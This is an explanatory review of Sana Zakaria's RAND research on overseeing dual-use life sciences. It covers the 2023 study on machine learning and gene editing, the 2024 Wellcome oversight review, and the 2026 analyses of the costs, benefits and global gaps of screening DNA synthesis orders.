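# Sana Zakaria on governing dual-use life sciences research and biosecurity oversight

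## Dual-use oversight and Zakaria's broad reviews of it, 2023 and 2024

Sana Zakaria is a Senior Research Leader at RAND, a non-profit research organisation that advises governments, where she studies how new technologies affect society and biosecurity. She heads RAND Europe's Frontiers of Technology hub and manages the European staff of RAND's AI Technology and Security Policy Center, according to her profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP, *Dr Sana Zakaria*). An earlier profile on the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's site (EBRC, *Sana Zakaria*) also lists her as a member of a scientific expert group that advises on the Biological Weapons Convention.

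### Who governs dual-use research

Much of biology is dual-use in a loose sense, because techniques that help make a vaccine can also help make a pathogen. "Dual-use research of concern" is a narrower term for life sciences research whose results someone could misuse, with little change, to cause serious harm. The usual example is an experiment that shows how a bird flu virus could start to spread between mammals. Surveillance teams can use the result to recognise a dangerous strain, but a malicious reader can also learn from it which mutations to try.

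No single body controls such work. Universities and institutes review proposals through their own committees, which see only what their researchers want to do. Funders can refuse money or attach conditions to it. In the United States, a 2024 federal policy required institutions to identify and review risky projects, and a 2025 executive order called for that policy to be revised or replaced. Regulators license laboratories. The National Academies' catalogue of national rules includes a Canadian law that requires laboratories handling human pathogens to hold a licence, obtain security clearance for staff, undergo inspections and designate a biological safety officer. Export authorities decide whether listed organisms and equipment may leave a country. Internationally, the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons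 but has no inspectorate to check on its members.

Zakaria and her co-authors usually write about "oversight mechanisms", meaning any rule or norm that steers research, from laws and treaties to funding conditions, standards and codes of conduct. A related idea is responsible innovation, which means considering a technology's risks and social effects while developing it and adjusting the work accordingly.

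Some oversight can happen outside the laboratory, because researchers commonly buy synthetic nucleic acids, which are DNA or RNA that commercial providers make to order from a written sequence. In synthesis screening, the provider checks both the order and the customer before supplying it. Software compares the order with databases of sequences of concern, which call for extra checks because they could contribute to harm. The provider also verifies the customer's identity and checks that they have a legitimate use. Both checks are needed because some customers, such as vaccine developers, have good reasons to order sequences of concern. According to RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, screening remains largely voluntary and uneven across the European Economic Area, a gap that the proposed European Biotech Act would address.

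### Machine learning meets gene editing

In *Machine Learning and gene editing at the helm of a societal evolution*, Zakaria, Marler and colleagues (2023) examined how the merging of these two fast-moving fields affects policy. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data. Gene editing means inserting, replacing or deleting DNA in a living organism, but they used the term broadly to include engineering biology, the redesign of organisms for useful purposes. They called the work a small-scale pilot and limited it to the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the European Union.

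In the first, retrospective half of the study, the team ran a software-assisted scan of recent developments, interviewed experts, and built timelines that set technical milestones beside major policies in the four regions. They scored 66 technologies at the intersection on a standard readiness scale, from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven commercial product). The average was 4.4 and nothing scored above 6, so most of the field had reached about the stage of working in a laboratory. They also sorted policies by how governments had arrived at them.

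| Style | What policymakers do | Example from gene editing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Restrict or prohibit before any harm appears | The EU's strict directive on genetically modified organisms |
| Proactive | Weigh benefits and harms early, in steady dialogue with scientists | International guidelines on stem cell research |
| Reactionary | Respond to an incident or controversy | China's temporary ban after the birth of gene-edited babies |
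| Legacy | Apply existing rules from another domain | US regulators' use of pesticide and toxic-substance laws for gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a population |

Gene-editing policy developed over decades and was mostly cautious and focused on regulation. AI policy came in bursts, which the authors attribute more to geopolitical rivalry than to technical progress, and it favoured innovation until about 2021. Governments halted work after a scare in gene editing, but sped up AI work in response to a rival's national AI plan.

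The study's summary reports "little to no policy development" where the fields met, while its conclusion reports no evidence of any. The summary's wording is safer, because Zakaria and her co-authors did find a long-running debate over AI as a medical device, where regulators had mostly approved only algorithms that cannot change after approval. They also conceded that a more systematic search might turn up more. In *Nations Must Collaborate on AI and Biotech—or Be Left Behind* (2023), a RAND commentary that accompanied the study, Zakaria and Timothy Marler called the situation a policy vacuum. One interviewee attributed it to the problem belonging to no particular agency or country, and to nobody having yet exploited the gap.

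The 2023 study's account of AI is out of date. Its leading examples were AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and ESMFold, Meta's faster but less accurate rival. AI tools that design new biological molecules and sequences have since become more prominent. The Wellcome Sanger Institute (2024) described OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor that the company Profluent created with AI and that does not exist in nature. Bill Drexel, writing for the Hudson Institute, described Evo 2, a 2025 model that was trained on almost 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and can write new genetic code. A footnote in the study reports that only an expert in biology could use the models to develop a biological weapon, but this was one interviewee's judgement of the models of that year and should not be applied to later ones. There are also more policy proposals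 now. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* covered a new RAND report with nine strategies for reducing the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons.

### A game set in 2045

For the second half of the study, 13 experts met online on 5 July 2023 for a seminar game, a structured discussion in which participants play decision makers. They considered three scenarios for 2045. In the first, states and technology giants race each other under few domestic rules, and scalable biological weapons exist. In the second, countries have agreed limits on military biotechnology, but innovation is too slow to meet the demand for climate-resistant crops. The third has strict global governance and a thriving black market, including assassinations with personalised biological weapons. Teams playing the United States, China and Europe each wrote policies meant to work in all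 three scenarios, then responded to the other teams' policies.

The American team doubted that anyone could prevent every harmful use. It wanted to regulate end products rather than research processes, and to build the capacity to produce medical countermeasures on demand. The European team would have limited human gene editing to preventing and treating disease, with public deliberation, clinical trials and ethical review as successive requirements. The Chinese team pursued growth, data and control of supply chains. The only clear area of agreement was terrorism, since no government gains when a cult or a lone individual gets hold of a pathogen.

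The game is weak evidence of what states would do. The experts' geographical coverage was limited, time was short, and the "Chinese" position is what participants playing China thought Beijing would want. RAND staff also chose the forces that drive the scenarios at an internal workshop, and the authors acknowledge that another group might have chosen differently. The game is better seen as a way to generate options, and several of the recommendations trace back to it.

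### What the 2023 study recommended

Five of the nine recommendations are fairly general: study technology and policy together across countries, reward international coordination, develop common standards, support public dialogue, and plan a workforce that understands both fields. The other four have more to do with dual-use research.

Zakaria and colleagues want governments to regulate both upstream, before anyone applies a technology, and downstream, at the point of application. They argue that upstream rules alone will miss some applications, because nobody can foresee them all, and that downstream rules alone come late. This goes further than the American team, which had argued that outcomes are what matter for biotechnology. The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council took a somewhat different position in *The governance of engineering biology*, recommending that governments govern products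 from the earliest stages according to their emerging properties, regardless of the platform technology they came from. Both positions favour starting early, but they differ on whether the underlying tool is ever the right thing to regulate. That question matters a good deal for preventing misuse, because terrorists do not bring products to market.

Zakaria and colleagues favour data as the upstream point of control. They argue that governments should regulate who can obtain data and how it spreads, because hardware and software change faster than any regulator can adapt, while the underlying classes of data probably will not. The argument is attractive, but a large amount of sequence data is already public. GenBank, the public American sequence database, held 19.6 trillion base pairs when they wrote, and it exchanges data daily with its European and Japanese counterparts. Copies that others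 have already downloaded cannot be taken back. In the same study, they also identify poor access to good data as a main barrier to the medical benefits. Access rules therefore look most useful for new and unusually hazardous datasets, a narrower proposal than the study's wording suggests.

The knowledge bank came out of the game's second round. Countries would use it to pool biosecurity measures, technology standards and frameworks, much as police forces share intelligence through Interpol. Access controls are intended to stop people from using the bank's contents for harm. The proposal does not specify who would run the bank or decide on access.

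Their last recommendation is that policy should change form as a technology matures. The cycle runs as follows:

1. While a technology is untested, governments take a pre-emptive stance and restrict it to prevent harm and misuse.
2. Once it works in a laboratory, they turn proactive, working out rules in dialogue with scientists, companies and the public so that development can go on ethically.
3. After trials in real-world settings, when the uses have become apparent, they rely on existing legal frameworks where these fit and react quickly to new uses where they don't.
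4. If the technology then changes direction or evolves significantly, the cycle starts again.

The study's average score of 4.4 would have placed machine learning applied to gene editing at the second step in 2023, but scores for the individual technologies varied enough that they would have needed different treatment at the same time. The authors call the scheme simplified and suggest trying it in a sandbox, a controlled setting where regulators test rules on a small scale before extending them.

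The sequence makes sense for ordinary products, because early caution can relax as experience accumulates. It fits dual-use research less well. A technique becomes most useful to an attacker at about the point where it is reliable and widely known, which is when the cycle moves towards reaction, and reacting to a deliberate outbreak means reacting to deaths. The third step is also hard to reconcile with the history as Zakaria and her co-authors read it, because they judged that precaution had served gene editing better than reactive and legacy approaches had served AI. A government that adopted the cycle would probably want to exempt the few capabilities where a single failure is intolerable and keep them under pre-emptive rules however mature they become.

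The Center for Genetics and Society's *AI and Human Gene Editing* criticized the study from a different angle, placing RAND Europe among the optimists about AI and quoting a call to focus on the harms AI already does. The criticism has some merit, because the study describes much of Europe's resistance to modified crops as lacking scientific justification. Existential risk was also not a primary concern in the game, though the European team complained about that omission.

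### The 2024 review for Wellcome

Wellcome, a London-based charitable foundation that funds health research, then commissioned RAND Europe to review oversight much more broadly. It had done so once before, for the 2019 study *Oversight of emerging science and technology*, which Zakaria did not co-author. That study defined oversight as a process of stewardship that guides new science over time. The new review appeared in December 2024 in two volumes, one on the technologies and one on their oversight. Zakaria is listed first among the oversight volume's eleven authors.

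RAND's *State-of-play and future trends on the development of oversight frameworks* describes how the team studied oversight of engineering biology, human embryology, neurotechnology and organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues that mimic organs. They combined desk research, statistical analysis of publications, interviews, case studies, an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, and an online exercise to gather expert judgement. Sixteen short overviews describe oversight in the UK, the US, the EU and international forums, and twelve case studies add examples from elsewhere. The mechanisms range from legislation and treaties to standards, ethical guidelines, codes of conduct and declarations, and they differ greatly in how binding they are and how strongly they are enforced.

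Engineering biology has too many uncoordinated rules. In *Is policy keeping up with science and technology breakthroughs?*, Wellcome's account of the findings, Ignacio Vázquez described researchers navigating a labyrinth of different and sometimes conflicting laws. The review proposes maps that show researchers which mechanisms apply and how they connect. Vázquez also pointed to the UK's sandbox, where regulators and scientists test agile rules before the government extends them nationally.

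The team treated AI as a research tool that, together with data platforms, cuts across the other four fields, and asked how it changes each field and what that means for oversight. In embryology, for example, the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act governs what clinics do with embryos, but its drafters did not have in mind software that helps choose between them. The Act still applies, but it does not address this change in how embryos are chosen.

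RAND addresses the review's eight priority considerations to everyone involved in research, but they are fairly easy to sort by who could carry them out. Governments would have to find practical common ground across borders and coordinate internationally to reduce risks. They would also have to build adaptive practices and anticipatory strategies into oversight, so that rules change as a technology does and preparation starts before it arrives. Funders are well placed to pay for the process maps, make equity part of every programme they support, and involve the public while choices are still open. Supporting and scaling up new kinds of oversight needs both governments and funders, since a government has to permit an experiment such as a sandbox and somebody has to pay to run and evaluate it. As worded, none of the eight has a deadline, a responsible body or a measure of success. These omissions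 are forgivable in a survey of five areas, but they leave readers to make most of the hard decisions.

### What a voluntary norm can do

The 2023 study includes a good example of the softer end of that range. UK law had regulated work on human embryos since 1990, and in 2001 the US government barred federal money for new embryonic stem cell research, but scientists had little common guidance. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, provided it, and its 2016 guidelines became the default in all four regions that Zakaria and colleagues studied. The society has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone, but its guidelines work because others use them. Review committees need a standard for judging proposals, journals and funders need one to cite, and researchers who want a career have good reason to stay within what their peers accept.

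In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. The 2016 guidelines had already called for a prohibition on editing embryos for reproduction. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that, after the births, the organisers of a summit in Hong Kong declared the risks too great for clinical trials, and prominent scientists called for a moratorium. The Chinese state imposed a ban. Voluntary norms restrain people who care about their standing, but the person a biosecurity official worries about most may not care about it.

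Such norms can also be slow to change. Stanford's *2025 Asilomar Conference on Oversight of Neural Organoids* (2026) faults professional societies for updating their guidelines too slowly to keep up with research on lab-grown brain tissue. In biosecurity, the comparable norms are the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering, has endorsed them and wants the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to do the same. Their endorsement would spread the guidelines further but wouldn't give anyone the power to enforce them.

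### Does adaptive oversight work?

Both reviews conclude that oversight should be adaptive and anticipatory, and few people seem to disagree. The OECD's *Framework for anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* builds a similar approach from five interdependent elements, including strategic intelligence, the OECD's term for horizon scanning, forecasting and technology assessment. Working out what a government would have to do differently from day to day is harder.

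Someone has to monitor the whole field. At present, as Stanford describes the organoid case, university boards evaluate one protocol at a time, national academies report only when someone funds them to, and no international body monitors the field. Monitoring achieves little unless an official also has the authority to change a rule without waiting years for new legislation, and knows in advance what evidence should prompt the change. All this takes permanent staff. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) comes closer to this level of detail, with mechanisms for sharing data, coordinating agencies and training a workforce. However, rules that keep changing are harder to follow, and every new experimental mechanism further complicates the oversight system that the Wellcome review set out to map.

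It is difficult to tell whether oversight works, because deliberate biological attacks are so rare that a decade without one proves little about the rules in force. Neither review's methods compare outcomes under adaptive and conventional oversight. The delay between a new capability and a governance response is easier to measure. According to the 2023 study's timeline, scientists in China edited human embryos with CRISPR, the most widely used gene-editing technique, in 2015, and edited babies followed in 2018. The World Health Organization's governance framework came in 2021, six years after the embryo experiments, which is a poor result for a risk that people had discussed from the start.

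Organoids are a more recent test of whether oversight adapts. The Wellcome review reported in 2024 that they had no specific regulatory framework, and in May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics was still describing missing oversight of neural organoids and proposing guidance to fill the gap. People had anticipated the problem, but no one with the authority to fix it had acted. A fair test would also check whether regulators ever loosen a precaution once the evidence shows it is unnecessary, since adapting includes loosening rules as well as tightening them.

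Universities would have to do much of this work through their review committees, but Zakaria does not appear to have published a study specifically on institutional review of dual-use research of concern. Others at RAND have come closer. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), from RAND's Meselson Center, offers institutions a toolkit for deciding whether to disclose potentially hazardous findings. Zakaria's own work approaches dual-use research through oversight in general and through the screening of DNA and RNA orders. The success of screening is easier to check, because an inspector can place a test order and see whether the provider ships it.

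## What screening DNA orders would cost and save in the European Union

In March 2026, Zakaria and five co-authors (Gabriella Franchi, Matt Sharkey, Adam Urwick, Manpreet Bhangal and Richard Bruns) published RAND's cost–benefit analysis of screening DNA orders in the EU, which they describe as the first quantitative one at European level. The analysis starts from the problem that a provider that screens pays for staff time and sometimes delivers more slowly, while everyone benefits from a prevented outbreak. A competitor that skips the checks can deliver faster and charge less. Customers can also move their orders to a provider or country with weaker rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Each firm therefore has a reason to screen less than would be best for society, even if its managers believe in screening.

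RAND counts about 150 companies that make custom DNA or RNA in the EU, in a market worth roughly $800 million to $1.1 billion a year. No EU law requires them to screen orders. Most of the three providers that the team interviewed favoured a mandate, because they struggle to compete with firms that do not screen or that ignore the results. Three providers are too few to judge opinion across the industry.

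### The three options

The paper compares voluntary guidance, an EU-wide mandate and funding conditionality, under which recipients of research grants or public contracts must buy DNA only from providers that screen orders. It measures each option against current practice, so the screening that companies already do is not counted as a benefit of any option.

| | Voluntary guidance | Funding conditionality | EU-wide mandate |
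|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A European Commission recommendation with a code of conduct | Conditions in grants from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and its successor | A regulation that applies directly in every member state |
| Providers | Screen if they choose to | Must screen to serve EU-funded customers | Must screen, keep records and report suspicious orders |
| Universities and researchers | Adopt the code through training and ethics processes | Buy from screening providers and prove it at audit | Buy from compliant providers and cooperate with inspections |
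| Enforcement | Reputation only | The Commission's agencies can disallow costs, suspend payments or end a grant | National authorities inspect and impose penalties |

Each option has a precedent. In 2008 the Commission issued a voluntary code for nanotechnology research, and many governments cited its principles, but none turned the code into law. Horizon Europe applicants already make declarations on ethics and security and accept audits, so a screening condition would need few new procedures. The closest model for the mandate is the EU's regulation of explosives precursors, chemicals that have many ordinary uses but can also be made into explosives. It requires sellers to verify their customers, keep transaction records for at least 18 months and report suspicious purchases to a national contact point within 24 hours.

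Under a mandate, the Commission's Joint Research Centre could maintain the list of sequences of concern, and Europol could analyse reports from the national contact points. The paper presents these arrangements as a plausible design, and the final law may differ.

### How the model works

The model is a spreadsheet with more than 200 uncertain inputs. It runs 1,000 times, each time drawing a value for every input from a range and calculating the result (a Monte Carlo simulation). It covers ten years and discounts future costs and benefits at 4% a year.

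The baseline risk comes mainly from a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which, according to RAND, experts put the annual chance of a biological event about as harmful as COVID-19 at 1.5%, given current AI capabilities. The model uses an average of 1% for 2027 and raises it as the synthesis market grows. Such an event would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion, counting both economic losses and lost years of healthy life. The model also includes smaller outbreaks, agricultural disruption and local attacks, but most of the benefit comes from avoiding large pandemics.

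By a rough calculation, a 1% chance of losing €20 trillion is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. The mandate's estimated benefit in 2027 is €2.9 billion, or about 1.5% of that. The share is small because the model counts only events that start in the EU and involve an ordered sequence, and screening would not stop all of those.

About half of the risk comes from accidents, and roughly half of that accidental risk comes from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, which would pass customer screening. The model estimates the accidents prevented by multiplying the share of unscreened orders that the policy would bring under screening, the effectiveness of screening, and the share of accidents that come from laboratories without approval.

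The other half of the risk comes from deliberate attacks. Some of the model's attackers know nothing about screening and order from any company. Others understand the system, try a limited number of times to get around it, and give up if every attempt fails. The mandate stops 35% of attacks (90% range: 23% to 49%), funding conditionality stops 6%, and voluntary guidance stops 1%. The mandate's main weakness is that many suppliers are outside the EU.

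The model assumes that a legitimacy check costs €100 per flagged order and that providers will flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders, which averages €0.50 to €4 across all orders. This estimate is meant to be conservative, since better tools could bring the cost of a check below €75 and some companies already cite $20. A legal duty also brings management and legal work, estimated at one to three times the direct cost, based on a Canadian study of regulation. The total cost to private actors would be about a fifth of the market's value. Synthetic DNA and RNA usually make up less than 1% of a research budget, so research costs would rise by at most 0.2%.

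Lost research is the largest single cost of a mandate, accounting for €310 million of an average €660 million a year. Providers currently reject fewer than 0.001% of orders, but the study predicts that legal liability would make them more cautious and lead them to wrongly reject 0.01% to 0.11%. It also predicts that researchers would place 0.6% fewer orders in the EU under a mandate and 0.1% fewer under funding conditionality, with no change under voluntary guidance. Each lost order costs the EU €1,000 on average (range €100 to €3,100). These estimates leave out some of the longer-term effects on innovation and competitiveness, which the study discusses but does not quantify.

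### What the headline figures mean

RAND's summary lists annual net benefits of €193 million for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for funding conditionality and €4.6 billion for the mandate, with about €6 of benefit for every €1 the mandate costs. That ratio and a net benefit of €4.6 billion imply costs of about €0.9 billion and benefits of about €5.5 billion. The study's detailed table for the mandate has roughly those numbers (costs of €0.98 billion and benefits of €5.5 billion), but they are for 2036, the last year of the period. For all three options, the average over the ten years is lower.

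| Option | Average annual cost | Average annual benefit | Average annual net benefit | Net benefit in 2036 | Average benefit per €1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | €193 million | €4.70 |
| Funding conditionality | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | €1.1 billion | €6.60 |
| EU-wide mandate | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | €4.6 billion | €6.20 |

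The mandate's net benefit averages €3.5 billion a year over the ten-year period. The ranking of the options stays the same.

Funding conditionality returns slightly more per euro than the mandate, but the mandate is still worth the extra money. Moving from conditionality to a mandate costs another €520 million a year and brings about €3.2 billion in extra benefits, or around €6 for each additional euro.

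The 90% range for the mandate's average net benefit runs from a loss of €400 million to a gain of €14 billion, and about 7% of simulations end in a loss. The authors write that stronger enforcement brings greater certainty, but they report that voluntary guidance has the lowest probability of a net loss. In most years the policy would cost money and have no visible benefit, because no pandemic would have happened even without it.

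### Why benefits rise faster than coverage

A toy example, not taken from the study, shows why the last providers that don't screen matter so much. Suppose a buyer tries three providers at random and needs only one that doesn't screen. If half of all providers screen, the chance that all three do, and the buyer is stopped, is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If 90% screen, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which is almost six times as high even though coverage has less than doubled.

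RAND's results follow the same pattern. Accident prevention rises in proportion to the number of newly screened orders, because people who order a dangerous sequence by mistake don't try to evade screening. Average benefits from preventing accidents are 3.3 times as high under the mandate as under conditionality (€1.8 billion versus €550 million), while those from preventing attacks are 6.2 times as high (€2.3 billion versus €370 million).

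Buyers don't choose suppliers at random, and the share of sales covered by screening is different from the share of companies that screen. Five large firms, all members of an industry consortium that commits to screening, earn 45–50% of the world's gene synthesis revenue. A rule that only required what these firms already do would add little security, however much of the market it covered.

### What would change the result

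The authors calculate how far several assumptions would have to move before the mandate's net benefit in 2036 fell to zero:

- The annual chance of a large pandemic would have to be below 0.06%, compared with the 1% they assume.
- The harm from such an event would have to be below €1 trillion, compared with €12–28 trillion.
- Compliance would have to be below 20%.
- More than 11% of current research would have to stop or leave the EU, compared with their estimate of 0.6%.

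The first of these margins looks too large. Screening costs the same however likely a pandemic is, while the benefits in the study's sensitivity analysis are almost proportional to that likelihood. The benefits of €5.5 billion would therefore fall to the level of costs at an annual chance of about 0.15%, not 0.06%. The experts could still have overestimated the chance by a factor of almost seven before costs exceeded benefits, but that is less than half the margin reported in the study.

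Compliance has the strongest effect on the mandate's benefits, which rise by about 1.4% for every 1% increase in the compliance rate. Costs depend most on the share of screened research that providers allow to go ahead. Market size also has a large effect on both, but because it moves costs and benefits together, it matters much less to the choice between options.

The weakest input is the estimate of pandemic risk. There is no long record of human-caused pandemics from which to estimate their frequency, so the model relies on expert judgement, and running it 1,000 times cannot correct an error that the experts share. The case for a mandate holds up fairly well if the forecast is moderately wrong, but it fails if the true risk is ten or twenty times lower than the experts think.

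The study is also inconsistent about effects abroad. According to its limitations section, the analysis does not quantify spillovers, but a later table includes them, raising the mandate's average annual benefit by about 50%, from €4.1 billion to €6.1 billion. The reasoning is that international suppliers often use one screening protocol for all their customers, so an EU rule could improve screening elsewhere and make outbreaks there less likely to reach Europe. That could happen, but firms might also relocate or apply stricter checks only to European orders. The study presents the gain as a scenario, not as its central forecast, and rightly excludes it from the headline figures.

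### The British analysis

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a similar analysis for the UK in December 2025. Its main result was about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, according to *Competitive Compliance*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute by Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), who expect broadly similar results in the United States. The science minister Lord Vallance told Parliament in February that the Centre had been invited to present the analysis to his department and its advisory panel, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026).

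The two studies reach the same broad conclusion, but they are not independent. RAND adapted its model from the Centre's, and Richard Bruns is an author of both. If the shared structure is wrong about how attackers behave or how often screening works, both results will be wrong in the same way. The difference between £3.50 and €6 suggests how much the return can vary when modellers change the inputs and adapt the method to another market. A study by an independent team using a different model would be a much better test.

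The British analysis also found that the UK's net benefits would be six times as high if screening improved worldwide. This effect is much larger than RAND's 50%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the British analysis assumes that global screening improves, while RAND estimates how much an EU law might improve it.

### Making a mandate work

David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz argued in a 2025 article that gaps in implementation could undermine oversight of synthetic nucleic acids. RAND cites their article when discussing the limits of national rules, which may apply unevenly depending on where a provider is based, where a customer places the order and how the supply chain works. An EU regulation would fix part of this problem by giving every member state the same rules, but national authorities would still have to enforce them.

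RAND heard about such gaps in its interviews. Providers had contacts in the UK and the US for reporting a worrying order but knew of none for the EU, and they did not know what authorities did with a report. Even within the industry consortium, each company maintains its own database of sequences to flag. Evaluations of the earlier explosives rules found that some sellers did not know their duties and that enforcement varied between countries. Since compliance affects the benefits more than any other variable, problems like these could reduce the benefits by more than the screening itself costs.

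The paper recommends introducing the rules in phases, defining the requirements clearly, aligning them with international practice and keeping paperwork low for small and medium-sized firms. It also suggests exempting orders below an agreed level of risk. Free screening software would help, although providers said their main expenses were training, labour and customer screening.

This advice is sensible, but the study does not test it. The team lacked the time and budget to estimate costs separately for small and large firms, and did not propose a timetable for the phases. Costs equal to a fifth of the market's value could be a serious problem for a small provider with low profit margins, especially if larger competitors can spread the fixed costs over many more orders. The Commission would need cost estimates by firm size before deciding how much help small firms should get.

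### Funding and prior positions

Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work, helped pay for the study. RAND's web page describes the work as both "commissioned by Sentinel Bio" and "independently initiated", two descriptions that are hard to reconcile. RAND states that its clients, donors and grantors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations". The report lists its funding as a gift from Sentinel Bio, other donations and RAND's own income, and names Sentinel Bio among the sources for its database of providers.

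The authors write that they want to inform policy, not advocate a single regulatory outcome. But Zakaria had already publicly asked the Commission to require order checks by all synthesis providers operating in the EU, as one of 16 people who signed the submission *Internal Security Strategy Consultation Feedback*. Other signatories included a programme director at Sentinel Bio, the chair of the industry consortium, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who also co-wrote the British analysis.

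None of this shows that anyone adjusted the numbers, and experts often form a view before they model a policy. But the funder, the lead author and a co-author of the parent model had all backed mandatory checks or worked with people who had, so outside scrutiny matters more than usual. RAND makes this fairly easy, since people can audit the model without programming skills and the team offers the full spreadsheet on request.

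### The European Biotech Act

The Commission proposed the European Biotech Act in December 2025. It is a package of two laws, a Regulation and a Directive (European Commission, 2026), and the Regulation covers screening. The proposal classes synthetic DNA and RNA as "biotechnology products of concern" and would create an EU-wide framework for them (Euronews, 2026). It would also make screening mandatory. When RAND published its study, negotiators had not settled the scope of the duties, how authorities would enforce them or how they would fit with existing export controls.

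RAND modelled a mandate that binds researchers as well as providers, so a laboratory that knowingly bought from an overseas company that does not screen could face penalties. If the final law covered only providers, the benefits would probably be smaller than RAND estimated.

The Directive has moved faster. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on it in June 2026, but the Directive deals with genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to the Cyprus News Agency (2026). The Regulation also covers some contentious subjects unrelated to biosecurity, and Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported a dispute over one of them in June. In July, a working party was still examining the Regulation, with two days set aside for its changes to clinical trials, according to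 the Council of the EU (2026). The Regulation's status after July is unclear, so in December 2026 it is safest to treat mandatory screening as a proposal, not law. The Council and the European Parliament must both approve the Regulation before any provider has to comply.

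## Why uneven screening worldwide matters, and how to widen it

RAND's EU analysis did not resolve the problem of suppliers outside the EU. Three months later, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) examined screening worldwide in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. They start from a map of DNA providers by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that develops screening tools and standards. Of more than 700 known providers, only 69 have screening that an outsider can identify. IBBIS also interviewed researchers in 15 African countries, who reported little or no screening by their suppliers, largely because few African countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis.

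The figure of 69 is a minimum, since a company can screen without advertising it. The total number of providers also depends on which companies are counted. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Sentinel Bio staff for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, only about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. Up to five times as many make oligonucleotides, which are much shorter strands. If all 69 companies sold gene-length DNA, they would make up about a third of that market's providers rather than a tenth.

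### Adopters on paper

Zakaria and her co-authors sort jurisdictions into three groups. They class the United States, the EU and New Zealand as adopters, which have formalised screening through regulation, legislation or binding policy. Partial adopters, such as the United Kingdom, rely on guidance or voluntary standards. Non-adopters, which include large parts of Asia, the Middle East and Africa and some of Latin America, have no explicit framework. The authors stress that most governments in this last group have never discussed screening, and few have rejected it.

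In June 2026, two of the jurisdictions classed as adopters had only proposed legislation: the EU's Biotech Act and a New Zealand bill. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the New Zealand bill had stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The UK, classed as a partial adopter, had been using guidance since October 2024. The guidance asks providers to verify every customer's identity and to keep records of orders for sequences of concern for at least three years, although no authority enforces it.

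The American case was also weaker than the label suggests. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a 2024 White House framework, which directed federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened. That condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, then carried a notice promising an update once a new framework was available. Epstein and his co-authors called the path forward "uncertain". Their article appeared five days after the asymmetries paper, and Sharkey is an author of both.

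The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a much stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

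- use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

The label now fits the United States better, but only for buyers with federal money. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that federal funds support 75% of American life sciences research, but biosecurity officials probably worry more about the rest. Suppliers that also serve private customers may choose to screen everyone, but nothing requires them to. A later administration can change the policy, NIST's duties depend on available funding, and bills to cover the whole market are still before Congress.

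### Four ways the gaps widen

Zakaria and colleagues argue that differences between countries grow if nobody intervenes, partly because of technical experience. Companies that have screened for years work with tested databases, trained staff and established procedures for doubtful orders. Standards bodies and governments then base new expectations on what these companies can do, so a company that starts today must meet a higher standard than they did when they started.

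Cost also discourages screening. The paper warns of a permanent two-tier market, in which firms that don't screen keep undercutting those that do. The cost gap may be easier to close than the others. Free software already checks sequences, so most of the expense is in checking customers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. If the customer places a single gene-length order worth $70 to $210, that cost falls from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%.

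Conflicting definitions of risk are harder to fix. The 2010 American guidance for providers covered sequences unique to regulated pathogens and toxins. The 2023 version added harmful sequences from unregulated organisms, and the 2024 framework narrowed the scope to regulated agents' genes that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The British guidance exempts a sequence that also occurs in an unregulated organism. Two conscientious providers can therefore treat the same order differently, and a small company without a biosecurity specialist may not know which rules to follow. IBBIS designed its free screening software, the Common Mechanism, partly for such companies. It is based in Switzerland so that people don't see the tool as one country's system.

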